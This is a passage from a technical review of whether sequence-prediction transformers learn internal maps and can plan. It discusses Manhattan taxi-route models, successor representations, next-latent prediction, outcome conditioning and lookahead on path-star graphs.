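They therefore designed two harder tests. The first checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and are heading for the same destination. They call this *compression*, because a model with a proper map should treat the two histories as one state. The second, *distinction*, checks whether the model recognises continuations that are possible from only one of two different states. The random-walk model scored nearly perfectly on distinction but only 0.50 out of 1 on compression. The shortest-route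 model scored 0.10 on compression and no more than 0.35 on either measure of distinction.

The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's journeys. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct journeys at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map".

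Finally, they forced the models to take detours. When random legal detours replaced 1% of moves, the shortest-route model's share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% of moves it fell to 8%. The random-walk model was far more robust, completing 74% of its journeys validly when 75% of its moves were random detours, and 51% when each detour was instead the legal move it had assigned the lowest probability.

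### The same model from the inside

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged this activity over many visits and subtracted the model's overall average to get a pattern for that intersection. They then identified the taxi's position on new journeys by finding the pattern closest to the model's activity. In layer 18 of 48, this worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

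The researchers tested whether the model used these patterns by "teleporting" the taxi. They chose two intersections, each one move from the destination but in different directions. When the taxi arrived at the first, they subtracted that intersection's pattern and added the pattern for the second. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would have been right from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections. Across the whole map, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

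A model could track the taxi's location without representing where the streets lead. To test for the second, Beckmann and colleagues put an intersection's pattern into the model, gave it a move, and measured which other intersection's pattern grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. They also trained a probe for each of the eight directions to read the next intersection from the model's activity. The probes were right 89.2% of the time, even for starting points left out of their training. Manhattan's grid is so regular that a probe might get some answers right by learning that "north" shifts every position in much the same way. The first test is less open to that objection, because the model itself has to produce the next position.

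The model also had a signal for the straight-line direction from the taxi to its destination, which the researchers call a *goal compass*. When they set it to a chosen direction and let the model make 12 moves, the taxi's path differed from that direction by a median of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal moves more than 99% of the time, but its success rate for destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

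The model learned to track the direction of its destination, even though it was trained on random walks, because each walk's description began with the place where it ended, and knowing the direction of that place helped to predict the moves. It needed no reward to learn this. Like the walks it was trained on, the journeys it generated were aimless, averaging 3.7 times the shortest length. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in the model's activity that controlled this wandering. Pushing the activity along it cut the average to 1.26 times the shortest length, while the share of journeys that ended at the destination fell only from 95% to 89%. The model could therefore travel quite directly, although its ordinary behaviour gave little sign of it.

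A model can use a compass and knowledge of the legal moves to get a taxi across a grid without comparing routes. This method would do badly in a maze, where the way to the goal often starts in the wrong direction. The compass shows that the model combines a goal with local knowledge of the streets, but not that it plans a route with a map.

### How a good map leads to wrong turns

Beckmann and colleagues explain the model's mistakes by how it stores positions. The patterns for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions of its activity, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another, and activating one partly activates others. This overlap, called *superposition*, does little harm while the signal for the true position is strong. If that signal weakens and the background activity grows, another intersection's pattern can dominate, and the model may make a move that is legal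 there but not where the taxi is.

Vafa's map test created these conditions. Its journeys had a median distance of 32 moves between start and destination, compared with 9 in training. Some taxis were therefore still far from their destination after 60 or more moves. Such situations made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the test, where they produced 57% of the illegal moves. This also casts doubt on Vafa's control map, which spread its errors at random. A fairer control would have concentrated them late in long journeys, as the model did.

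Most mix-ups of position were harmless. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so a model that confuses two of them still often makes a legal move. It can then recover because it tracks its position from several earlier positions, not just the latest one. When it did make an illegal move, clearing the background activity usually helped, cutting the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90% depending on the type of failure.

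Scores on the compression test depended heavily on how far away the destination was. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the model's activity at the end of both routes correctly identified the shared intersection. When they kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score was 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away and 0.17 for the most distant ones. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model represented one intersection as two.

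However, interference between positions doesn't explain all of the model's errors. When the researchers added the correct position's pattern after every move, the share of legal journeys in the map test rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. But success on the hardest journeys, those with detours, rose only from 63% to 72%, and compression only from 0.52 to 0.69.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Tests of output show how far anyone can rely on the model, but a failure could come from its map, its estimate of its position, or its choice of moves. Tests of internal activity can distinguish these causes, but only in the situations they sample. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cautions that probes can make an unsound map look sound, and that the results of existing output tests are sensitive to the threshold for counting a continuation as allowed.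 Beckmann's interventions go well beyond probes, and they make it hard to argue that the random-walk model has no street map. Vafa's results still matter for anyone who hopes to plan with that model, because planning means considering unusual sequences of moves, which are where the model is most likely to lose track of its position.

The favourable verdict also applies only to the models that trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on Vafa's other two:

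| Journeys used in training | Intersections read reliably | Streets read correctly by probe | Error when steering the compass | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |

All three models have a compass, but only the last has a good map. Neither model size nor the amount of training can explain this, because the second model is as large as the third and processed more data in total. Its training routes lacked variety, and a model trained only on sensible routes learns little about the other streets. The shortest-route model also shows how a probe can mislead. A probe read the taxi's position correctly 92% of the time, but editing the model's activations along the same probe's directions to teleport the taxi worked in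 only about a fifth of cases.

### Are these maps successor representations?

A network could encode which states lead to which without having an SR. It might instead have a one-step model, which covers only direct transitions between states, or embeddings that roughly reflect distance. Neither Noroozizadeh's nor Beckmann's study tests for an SR, but some of their measurements are relevant.

The smooth patterns in geometric memory also appear in a one-step model, so only their relative weights could identify a successor representation (SR). On a ring of 15 points, the smoothest patterns rise and fall once around the ring, and the next smoothest do so twice. In an SR with γ = 0.9, the second kind has 45% of the weight of the first, and raising γ towards 1 lowers this only to 26%. The simple network in Noroozizadeh's study learned almost only the smoothest patterns, so it blurred the ring more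 than an SR would at any γ.

Some deeper networks departed from an SR in the opposite way. Their embeddings zigzagged, with neighbours far apart and points two steps apart close together. An SR gives such alternating patterns little weight, unlike a one-step matrix. The zigzags usually disappeared when the researchers added a link from each point to itself. So these networks may have stored the links in a geometric form without adding up visits over many steps. A probe might still recover information about distant points from them, but that information would not come from an SR.

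Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model's patterns clustered much more by legal moves than by location. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clusters scored 0.57 against sets of legal moves and 0.19 against areas of the city. In an SR of intersections, corners a block apart would have similar patterns, and corners at opposite ends of Manhattan would have almost nothing in common. In the taxi model, nearby intersections had only slightly more similar patterns than distant ones with the same legal moves (0.29 against 0.21).

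This counts against an SR of places as the main principle, but not against every predictive map. The model's tokens are moves, so training favors grouping places by which moves come next. Successor features that counted future moves instead of future places would also group similar intersections, especially if they discounted later moves heavily. A test could check whether two intersections with the same legal moves have less similar patterns when the streets beyond them differ.

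In an SR, states that share a future should resemble each other, and discounting should make them more alike the sooner that future arrives. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a test of this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. They trained small transformers to find their way around graphs of 100 points, then compared states that led to different next tokens but to the same token two, three or four steps later. In random graphs, the similarity of these states exceeded that of random pairs by only 0.03 at two steps, 0.02 at three and 0.04 at four, on a scale where 1 means identical. In graphs that resembled street networks, the difference was about zero.

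These numbers show no sign of an SR, but the test could have missed one. Zhong and colleagues measured only the last layer, which is used to predict the next token, whereas positions in the taxi model were easiest to read in much earlier layers. The tokens in Zhong and colleagues' test also stood for moves, so two states could share a later token without leading to the same place.

The influence of habits is still harder to judge. The three taxi models plainly depended on the journeys in their training data, but an SR predicts a more specific effect than a better or worse map. A test could train two networks on the same streets, covered equally well, with walkers who usually turn north in one set and south in the other. If the networks formed SRs, the internal pattern for each corner should shift towards the places that network's walkers usually reached next, whereas if they formed one-step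 models of what is possible, the patterns should be much the same in both. Comparing shortest routes with random walks cannot settle this, because it changes both the habits and the coverage.

Direction of travel would be another test, since an SR for a one-way track covers only the stops ahead. The simple form of geometric memory cannot tell ahead from behind, because $\Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v)$ is the same in both directions. A full transformer can, since its other layers may treat the two directions differently. The taxi model respects one-way streets to the extent that it chooses legal moves, but this requires it to know only the next step. Researchers could activate one intersection's pattern and see whether the patterns for places two or three moves ahead become more active than those for places equally far behind, much as Ekman and colleagues did with dots in the visual cortex. Neither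 Beckmann's tests of streets nor Noroozizadeh's comparisons of embeddings include this test.

The evidence best supports the view that some models trained only to predict have maps, and that the taxi model's map is closer to a one-step model with directional information than to a table of discounted visits.

### Training a network to predict its own next state

If ordinary next-token training gives such uneven maps, a change to the training might improve them. A transformer can look back at any earlier token whenever it needs to, so it has little reason to summarise its history in one place. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, give it a reason. Their method, NextLat, trains a second, much smaller network $g$ alongside the transformer. From the transformer's last-layer activity $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$, it predicts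 what that activity will be one step later:

$$\hat h_{t+1}=g(h_t,x_{t+1})$$

Training penalises the difference between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the real $h_{t+1}$, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong tokens. The transformer therefore has to make its activity predictable from its previous activity and one new token. For the taxi, that means keeping a record of the current position that each move can update. The method uses no reward, so the result is still a pure predictor. The small network can be removed after training.

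Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, $h_t$ must be a *belief state*, meaning that it contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. This is because one can predict the next token from $h_t$, then predict the next activity from $h_t$ and that token, and repeat these steps to the end of the sequence without returning to the history. Real training only approaches perfect prediction, so the proof explains why the method might help but doesn't guarantee that it does.

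On the Manhattan random walks, NextLat raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. With random detours at three quarters of the moves, the share of valid journeys rose from 85% to 95%. The model's activity also occupied about a third as many dimensions. But another method, which trains the model to predict several future tokens at once, did equally well with detours and used nearly as few dimensions, so predicting further ahead may account for part of the gain.

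Beckmann and colleagues compared a NextLat model with an ordinary one of the same size and training. Probes read the streets correctly 94.8% of the time in the NextLat model and 81.9% in the ordinary one, and the NextLat model lost track of its position less than half as often. Yet on journeys with the most unlikely detours, it succeeded only slightly more often (78.5% versus 77.5%). The NextLat model did worse in their other test of streets, in which they insert one intersection's pattern and observe which one appears next. They suspect that this test is unreliable for the smaller models because it supplies one past position where the model normally uses several.

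Predicting several tokens at once can teach a model steps that never occur in the data, a drawback that NextLat may avoid. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with two paths, one from A through C to E and the other from B through D to E. A simple model that learned to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the nonexistent step from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. A planner using such a map would attempt impossible steps. Zhong and colleagues reduce the problem by tying the predictions to the model's actual later activity, which is close to the idea behind NextLat.

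NextLat strengthens a one-step model, since $g$ describes how the state changes with each token. To train something like an SR, the target would have to be a discounted sum of later activity, $\psi_t=h_t+\gamma\psi_{t+1}$. For planning, a one-step model has the advantage that a program can use it to simulate rarely taken routes, although errors may build up with each step.

The benefits for language are much less clear than those for taxis. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The better of two NextLat versions averaged 59.2% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training, but was slightly worse at predicting the next token. On simple children's stories, probes predicted words up to 20 tokens ahead better from a NextLat model's activity than from an ordinary model's. This suggests that the NextLat model's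 activity contains more information about later words, but it does not show that the model uses this information to choose what to write.

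## How can a predictor's knowledge be put to a goal it was not trained for?

A predictor gives probabilities for what comes next and has no preference among outcomes, so the user has to supply the goal. One way is to have it predict what usually comes next in cases where the goal is reached. Another is to extract a map from the network and pass it to a separate planning program. Researchers have made both work in small worlds. They have also found that a network can store a fact and still fail to use it when a question differs from those it was trained on.

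### Conditioning on the outcome

Imagine going through the logs of walks, discarding every walk that did not end at the pharmacy, and predicting the next corner from the rest. Bayes' rule relates this new prediction to the ordinary one:

$$P(\text{next step}\mid\text{now, goal reached})\;\propto\;P(\text{next step}\mid\text{now})\times P(\text{goal reached}\mid\text{next step})$$

The first factor is the walkers' habit. The second is a prediction about which states will come later, which is what an SR stores. If reaching the goal ends the walk and there is no discounting, the second factor equals the SR's entry for the goal.

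In the small maze, where Y lies beyond B, suppose the old habit goes to B one time in ten and from there to Y one time in ten. Only one walk in a hundred then ends at Y. Conditioning on Y gives:

| Choice | Old habit | Chance of then reaching Y | Product | Conditioned prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start to B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B to Y | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
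| B to Z | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that follows the conditioned prediction goes to B and then to Y every time. The same habit misled the SR agent when it had to compare 5 at X with 10 at Y. Conditioning avoids that error because someone has already chosen Y, but it doesn't help the agent choose between X and Y.

This idea is known as *planning as inference*. *Active Inference in String Diagrams* (2023) describes an agent's habits as its starting probabilities over policies. The agent plans by inferring how likely each policy is to have led to the outcome it prefers. Han, Tani and Doya (2021) built a network that works this way for a simulated navigation task in *Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference*. The network acted habitually by following its starting probabilities, and pursued goals by updating them on a desired future observation. When some outcomes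 are more desirable than others, the usual approach, according to *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021), is to weight each policy by the exponential of its expected reward. Piray and Daw's default representation works similarly.

There are two ways to get a conditioned prediction from a network. The first is to write the outcome at the start of every training sequence, so that ordinary next-token prediction learns the conditional probabilities directly. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) points out that any experience, however poor, is then a correct example of how to get the result it got. Decision Transformers (2021) made this approach popular by conditioning on a target score. The taxi model was also trained this way, with the destination at the start of each training sequence. This helps explain why its routes usually reach the destination but wander on the way. Conditioning on arrival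 preserves the habits of the training journeys that arrived, including their detours.

The second way needs no labels. A program has an ordinary predictor generate many continuations and keeps those that reach the goal. In the maze this takes about a hundred attempts for each success, and the number rises quickly for rarer goals. The program does the searching. A predictor trained with labelled outcomes has already learned which continuations go with the goal and need not compare futures when it chooses, so success is evidence only for the use claim.

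Neither way can find a step that never occurs under the habit, since the first factor would be zero. *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference* (2020) describes an advantage of staying close to habit. A body with many joints can move in far more ways than a network could learn to predict, so plans made of unfamiliar movements tend to be wrong.

### Credit for luck

Suppose the pharmacy is about to close. The main road gets the walker there in time on nine evenings out of ten. A shortcut over a railway crossing gets her there in time on only three out of ten, because the barrier is usually down. She still prefers the shortcut and takes it three times out of four.

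A quarter of walkers take the main road and 90% of them arrive in time, so 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 of all walks are successful ones by the main road. Three quarters take the shortcut and 30% of them arrive in time, which gives the same share, 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225. A predictor conditioned on arriving in time therefore takes the shortcut half the time, although the shortcut is only a third as likely to work. The barrier was up in every successful walk by the shortcut, and an agent that copies the turn towards the crossing can't raise it.

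Even so, the walker would do better than before. Her old habit gets her there in time on 45% of evenings and the conditioned one on 60%, though always taking the main road would give 90%. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact conditioning on a yes-or-no goal never lowers the chance of success. In each state $s$, the relative improvement is at least

$$I(s)=\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of }Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of }Q(s,a)}\right)^{2}$$

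where $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of success after action $a$ if the old habit then continues, and the mean and standard deviation are over the actions the habit would choose. For the walker this is one third, which is exactly the gain from 45% to 60%. When the actions differ little, conditioning hardly changes anything. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and conditioning raises the overall rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Repeating the process can help. If the walker followed the conditioned habit for a while and conditioned again on the new logs, her success rate would rise to 75%, and a further round would bring it to 84%.

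Conditioning a model on a high score instead of the true goal can lead it to choose bad actions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a choice among three actions that appear equally often in the data. One always gives a reward of 1. Another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 picks this second action a third of the time, so it averages −0.17, although always picking the first would give 1. More data would not help, because the model already predicts correctly how likely each action is given a reward of 1, and choosing well depends on each action's average reward instead.

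Conditioning on a higher payoff can lead an agent to choose worse actions. Russo considers 100 slot machines, 99 of which pay 0.5 on average but vary widely, while one reliably pays about 0.9. An agent that conditions on a fairly high payoff picks the reliable machine, but if it conditions on a very high payoff, it favours the erratic machines and does worse than if it chose at random.

Paster and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, conditioning on a goal reliably achieves it only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no extra information about how chance events turned out. They therefore group past episodes by what the agent did, so that an episode's group gives no information about luck. They then label each episode with its group's average score and condition on that average. This raised the best average score, out of a maximum of 1, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four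 against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) also presents a method meant to separate what an agent controls from what it does not.

Language models escape this problem only while they write the whole text. Each token the model chooses is then added to the end, and Russo shows that copying successful sequences carries no penalty for luck in that case. In a story about the railway crossing, the model can write that the barrier was up, but it can't control the next lines if a real person writes them. Paster and colleagues count conversation among the tasks that involve chance.

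### Giving the map to a planner

The other route leaves the choice of steps to a conventional program, which needs an explicit map. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, 2024) obtained one from a modified transformer. A simulated agent walked at random through a room of 15 by 20 squares, seeing only the colour of its current square, which was one of four. One patch of 16 squares appeared twice, so the agent could tell where it was only from its past moves and observations. Trained on 2,048 walks of 400 steps each, the transformer learned to predict the next colour without any reward.

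The modification was a bottleneck that forced the network to compress its activity into one of 1,000 codes at each step before predicting. After training, the researchers counted which code followed which after each move, discarded the rare transitions, and treated the rest as a map. For each test, they took two places 300 steps apart on a new walk and used a standard shortest-path program to look for a shorter route between them.

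| Network | Next colour correct | Shorter route found | Length compared with the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, trying 100 random continuations | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 times |
| Bottleneck, trained to predict one step ahead | 98.9% | 6.6% | equal |
| Bottleneck, trained to predict three steps ahead | 99.1% | 99.6% | equal |

The two bottleneck networks predict the next colour about equally well and use the same solver, so the difference between them must come from their maps. The one-step network merged different squares that had the same neighbours, so its map contained shortcuts that don't exist. The three-step network had to keep those squares separate to predict further ahead. Its map also worked for a goal absent from training. When the researchers asked for routes that avoided a randomly chosen colour, the solver did just as well, with routes averaging 13.1 steps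 instead of 10.7.

The comparison with the ordinary transformer is less informative because the transformer had to plan by trying random continuations, a very weak form of search, and the researchers did not try to extract a map from it. Beckmann's later work on the taxi model suggests that an ordinary transformer can also have a map. The low score in the first row could therefore be due more to the planning method than to a lack of knowledge.

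Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, went beyond a list of connected squares and recovered rules that cover far more situations than anyone could list. STRIPS is a long-established language for planning problems, in which a state is a set of true facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which make facts true or false. To stack block A on block B, for instance, a robot must be holding A and B must have nothing on it. Afterwards, the robot's hand is empty and B is covered.

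The researchers trained transformers on sequences of actions in five domains: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, sliding tiles, crossing a maze and delivering packages. The networks learned to predict whether each action was possible at its point in the sequence. Each sequence began with a list of the facts true at the start but left out the states that followed. It ended with *test actions*, each of which was possible only if a particular fact was true. After training, the researchers inserted test actions at every point in a sequence and used the networks' predictions to reconstruct the states. They then worked out each action's preconditions and effects from what was true before and after it, and passed the resulting rules to a standard planner.

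The researchers compared two ordinary transformers with one that used *stick-breaking attention*, which favours the most recent relevant token. That suits the task, since whether a fact is true depends on the last action that changed it. These are the ranges over the larger versions of the five domains:

| Network | Longer sequences judged without error | Problems solved with rules from short sequences | Problems solved with rules from long sequences |
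|---|---|---|---|
| Stick-breaking attention | 96–100% | 98–100% | 93–100% |
| Ordinary, absolute positions | 24–51% | 98–100% | 0–1% |
| Ordinary, relative positions | 36–58% | 98–100% | 0–32% |

The ordinary transformers often made mistakes about what was possible in sequences longer than those in their training data. Yet their answers on short sequences contained nearly everything a planner needed, which tests of their own output on long sequences would not have shown. With eight blocks, the rules supported plans of more than 50 actions for starting positions and goals absent from training.

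The networks had help, though. About half the actions in their training sequences were impossible and labelled as such, whereas a log of walks doesn't record attempts to walk through walls. The test actions also gave the networks a list of the facts that matter. Without them, the stick-breaking network could still have predicted which actions were possible, but this method could not have extracted rules from it. Learning such rules from plain text, which comes with no such list, would be much harder.

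### When stored knowledge stays out of reach

Most people give a language model a goal by prompting it, which is much simpler than using a new training scheme or an outside planner. Lampinen's codebook experiment showed that transformers can recite a code and still fail to encode a message with it. Lampinen and colleagues found the same weakness in several other tasks.

In one experiment, a transformer was trained from scratch on 20,000 facts about made-up things, such as that one is fiercer than another. The training data also included the reverse of all but 200 of these facts, so the model had plenty of practice with reversal. It learned the 200 remaining facts in their original direction, and it could reverse facts given in the prompt. But it got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right from memory.

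Another task, modelled on Tolman's mazes, placed 20 objects in each maze. Agents learned to find 15 of them on request and often passed the other five, which were never the target in that maze. Some agents learned by reward and others by predicting the next step of ideal routes. Both groups did much worse when asked to go to one of those five.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to what training rewards the network for storing. Learning a route to a blue pyramid does not directly push the network to store the way to a red sphere in a form that the request "go to the red sphere" would retrieve. This explanation fits the codebook and reversal results, where the models plainly had the facts. In the maze, however, the imitating agents may have lacked a good map. They saw only ideal routes to their targets, and the taxi models trained on shortest routes formed poor maps.

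The failures also seem to contrast with Noroozizadeh's transformer, which learned single links and, after practice on some lines, chose the right first stop on others. Associations may explain the difference. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model did fairly well on held-out facts when related facts pointed to the answer, as when it had learned that eagles are birds and that other birds have wings. It did worse when they removed such cues. Stations on the same line have similar embeddings, which would give Noroozizadeh's network a cue of this kind that a made-up code lacks.

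Putting past episodes back into the input, which had helped with the codebooks, also let the models answer most of the held-out reversal questions. Irrelevant episodes did not help, so the benefit came from the content and not just from the extra text. In the mazes, past episodes clearly helped the agents, but they still did far worse than on familiar targets, perhaps because a long route is harder to work out from old episodes than a single fact.

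This test was easier than real use because the researchers chose the episodes. In the imitation mazes, they supplied only episodes from the same maze that featured the target and started near the agent. A real system would have to find the right episodes itself. The models also needed training in how to use information from their input. When the researchers removed training examples in which a fact and its reversal appeared together, accuracy on the held-out reversals was only about 12%, even with the right episodes supplied. The equivalent figure for codebooks was about 6%.

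Larger language models also store knowledge that they cannot always use. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that they can recognise answers to reversed questions even when they cannot produce them, which suggests that the problem is recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that models trained to reason do not reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further training with rewards improves this. Putting information in the input does not always fully replace storing it in the weights. In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026), the model recalled facts more easily from the input, but it did best on one conditional arithmetic task when the same information was in both the input and the weights.

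A model conditioned on an outcome has to respond to the name of the goal, so it may fail if that goal was never a target in training, even if it has learned every step needed to reach it. An outside planner can avoid this by breaking the new problem into predictions of the kind the model was trained to make. Núñez-Molina's networks only predicted whether an action was possible next, as they were trained to do, and the planner used those predictions to work out how to rebuild a tower of blocks.

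## Does the network itself search before it answers?

In the experiments with outside planners, the network only supplied predictions. To find out whether a network can also compare possible futures by itself, researchers have to look inside a *forward pass*, the single run through the layers that produces the next token. They need to find at least two futures represented there, including one the network rejects, and show that changing the predicted outcome of one changes the network's choice.

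Few experiments test all of this. In some, networks fail to learn to look ahead. In others, they learn rules that make search unnecessary. A few experiments, mostly in chess, come close to showing actual search.

### How much search fits into one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. If each layer follows one link of a route, a 12-layer network can follow at most 12 links before it answers. Brinkmann and colleagues studied an example of this step-by-step approach. According to *Spectral Journey* (2025), their six-layer transformer learned to find paths through binary trees by repeating a procedure from layer to layer.

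A network's depth limits how many steps it can take in sequence, but each layer processes all positions in the input at once. A layer could extend a hundred partial routes as quickly as one, if its activity can represent them all. Layers could also join partial routes. Once a network has computed where two links lead from every corner, it can combine these results to find where four links lead, then eight. Ten doublings, starting from a single link, would cover 1,024 links. This requires fewer layers than extending routes one link at a time, but more memory, because the number of partial routes grows quickly where streets branch.

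Working backwards from the destination can take even less computation. Suppose ten railway lines of five links each leave a central station, and the destination is at the end of one of them. A network that follows every line outwards has to check 50 links, while one that starts from the destination has to check only five.

Language models that write out their reasoning can get around the limit, because every written token gives them another pass and the text stores their intermediate results. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested such models on pictures of mazes, and GPT-5.5 solved 96% of them. The models turned each picture into a grid of tokens and then tried paths in writing, which took thousands of tokens. They stopped searching when a path was too long for their token budget. This search takes place in the text, so it is little evidence of what happens within one pass.

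### A first step that training does not teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that should be easy for a network that looks ahead. Each example contains a new path-star graph, in which several paths of randomly numbered points lead out from a centre. The model receives a shuffled list of links, the central point and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path to the goal. Because each graph is new, the model has to work from its input, unlike the transformers in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' experiments, which found paths in a graph they had memorised.

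Suppose the links are 3→7, 7→2, 3→6 and 6→0, and a model must find the path from 3 to 0. The answer is 3, 6, 0, and the only hard part is choosing 6 over 7. The model could follow both paths from 3 and check which one ends at 0, or it could find the link that leads into 0 and step back along it.

Ordinary training makes this choice very hard to learn. When the model learns to predict each token of the answer, it is given the correct earlier tokens, a practice called *teacher forcing*. To predict the 0, it already has "3, 6", so it only has to find the link that starts at 6 and copy the other end, which doesn't require the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. On a longer path, the same trick works for every point after the first step, and the model learns it quickly.

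Once the model can copy links, it predicts those later points correctly, so they can no longer help it learn to trace the whole path. Only the first step still produces errors, so the model must again learn a whole chain of lookups from one final answer. If each of four lookups had ten candidate operations, only one of the 10,000 possible chains would improve the model's predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning from the first step alone takes time that grows exponentially with the number of lookups. However, their proof treats learning as a choice among discrete operations, while real training adjusts weights gradually.

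Their experiments support this explanation. The researchers trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba models on 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training data, but on new stars they found the right path only about as often as random guessing would, or 20% of the time with five paths. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracked first-step accuracy during training and found that it rose on the training examples through overfitting but stayed at chance on new ones.

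A more familiar criticism of next-token prediction is that small errors add up. With a 1% chance of error per token, about 87% of 200-token answers contain a mistake. A program that checks the output and backtracks could repair many such mistakes, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no such program could recover a plan from a model that never learned the first step. Their own results suggest that a program could do so for stars, because the model follows any path it is started on. The program could do the searching by trying each first step in turn and checking the resulting paths against the list of links.

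The model could learn the task when the researchers had it write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre. But it then uses a separate pass for each link, so this does not show that one pass can trace the path. Better evidence comes from training that replaced the revealed answer with meaningless tokens, so that the model had to work out every point from the list of links alone. On most graphs this was so hard that the models could not fit the training data. On some easier graphs, though, they solved new examples, and they learned the points nearest the goal first. So at least on these graphs, the network could look ahead, and ordinary training had failed to teach it to do so.

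### Predicting one token further

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, made a smaller change by giving the network extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead. After training, they used only the ordinary next-token output. The network is still a pure predictor. On stars with two paths of five points, accuracy stayed at 50% with next-token training, however many examples the researchers used. Training the network to predict one further token as well raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

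They then used binary trees, where the path branches at every point, so copying the next link is no longer enough. Next-token training improved with more data and larger models, which supports the view that copying had been the obstacle on star graphs. But predicting several tokens still did better in most settings, so removing the shortcut cannot be its only benefit. The gap was largest with small models and small datasets, which also give the fairest comparisons because a large model with enough examples could memorise every possible small tree.

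Two further tasks require a model to work out much of the solution before it writes the first token. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, for example (97 − 40) / (14 − 11) = 19. In 3-SAT, it assigns true or false to seven variables so that all 45 conditions in a formula hold.

| Tokens predicted at once in training | Countdown solved | 3-SAT solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
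| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The improvement on Countdown is small, and Huang and colleagues report the best score each model reached at any point in training. Accuracy on 3-SAT improves by a large margin, but this does not show how the network finds its answer. Seven variables allow only 128 combinations, so a network might test many of them in parallel, or it might learn which values the conditions tend to rule out.

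Huang and colleagues worked out the method for the star in detail, using a simplified two-layer transformer. In the small star from before, the links are written as 3 7, 6 0, 7 2, 3 6, followed by the goal, 0, and the start, 3. In the first layer, each relevant position copies the token just before it, so the 0 in the link "6 0" stores 6, and the final position stores the goal, 0. In the second layer, the final position matches its stored 0 to the 0 in the list of links and copies the 6 stored there, which is the correct first step.

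The extra prediction helps because the token after next is the goal, which always appears just before the final position. Learning to predict it teaches the first layer to look one place back, even before the second layer is useful. With next-token training alone, the first layer can learn only through the second, which at first gives equal weight to every position. The correct answer, 6, never appears just before the final position, so early training pushes the first layer away from looking there. Huang and colleagues prove both effects for the simplified network. They also show that this network can represent the solution under either kind of training, so the failure is in learning it.

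An ordinary eight-layer transformer behaved similarly on stars with five paths. Trained to predict the next token, it got 97% of the training examples right but only 20% of new ones, no better than guessing. Trained to predict three tokens at once, it got everything right. When choosing the first step, the three-token model attended mainly to the goal, while the next-token model attended mainly to the start. The three-token model's attention to the goal fits backward tracing, but the researchers did not test whether altering the attention changed the choice.

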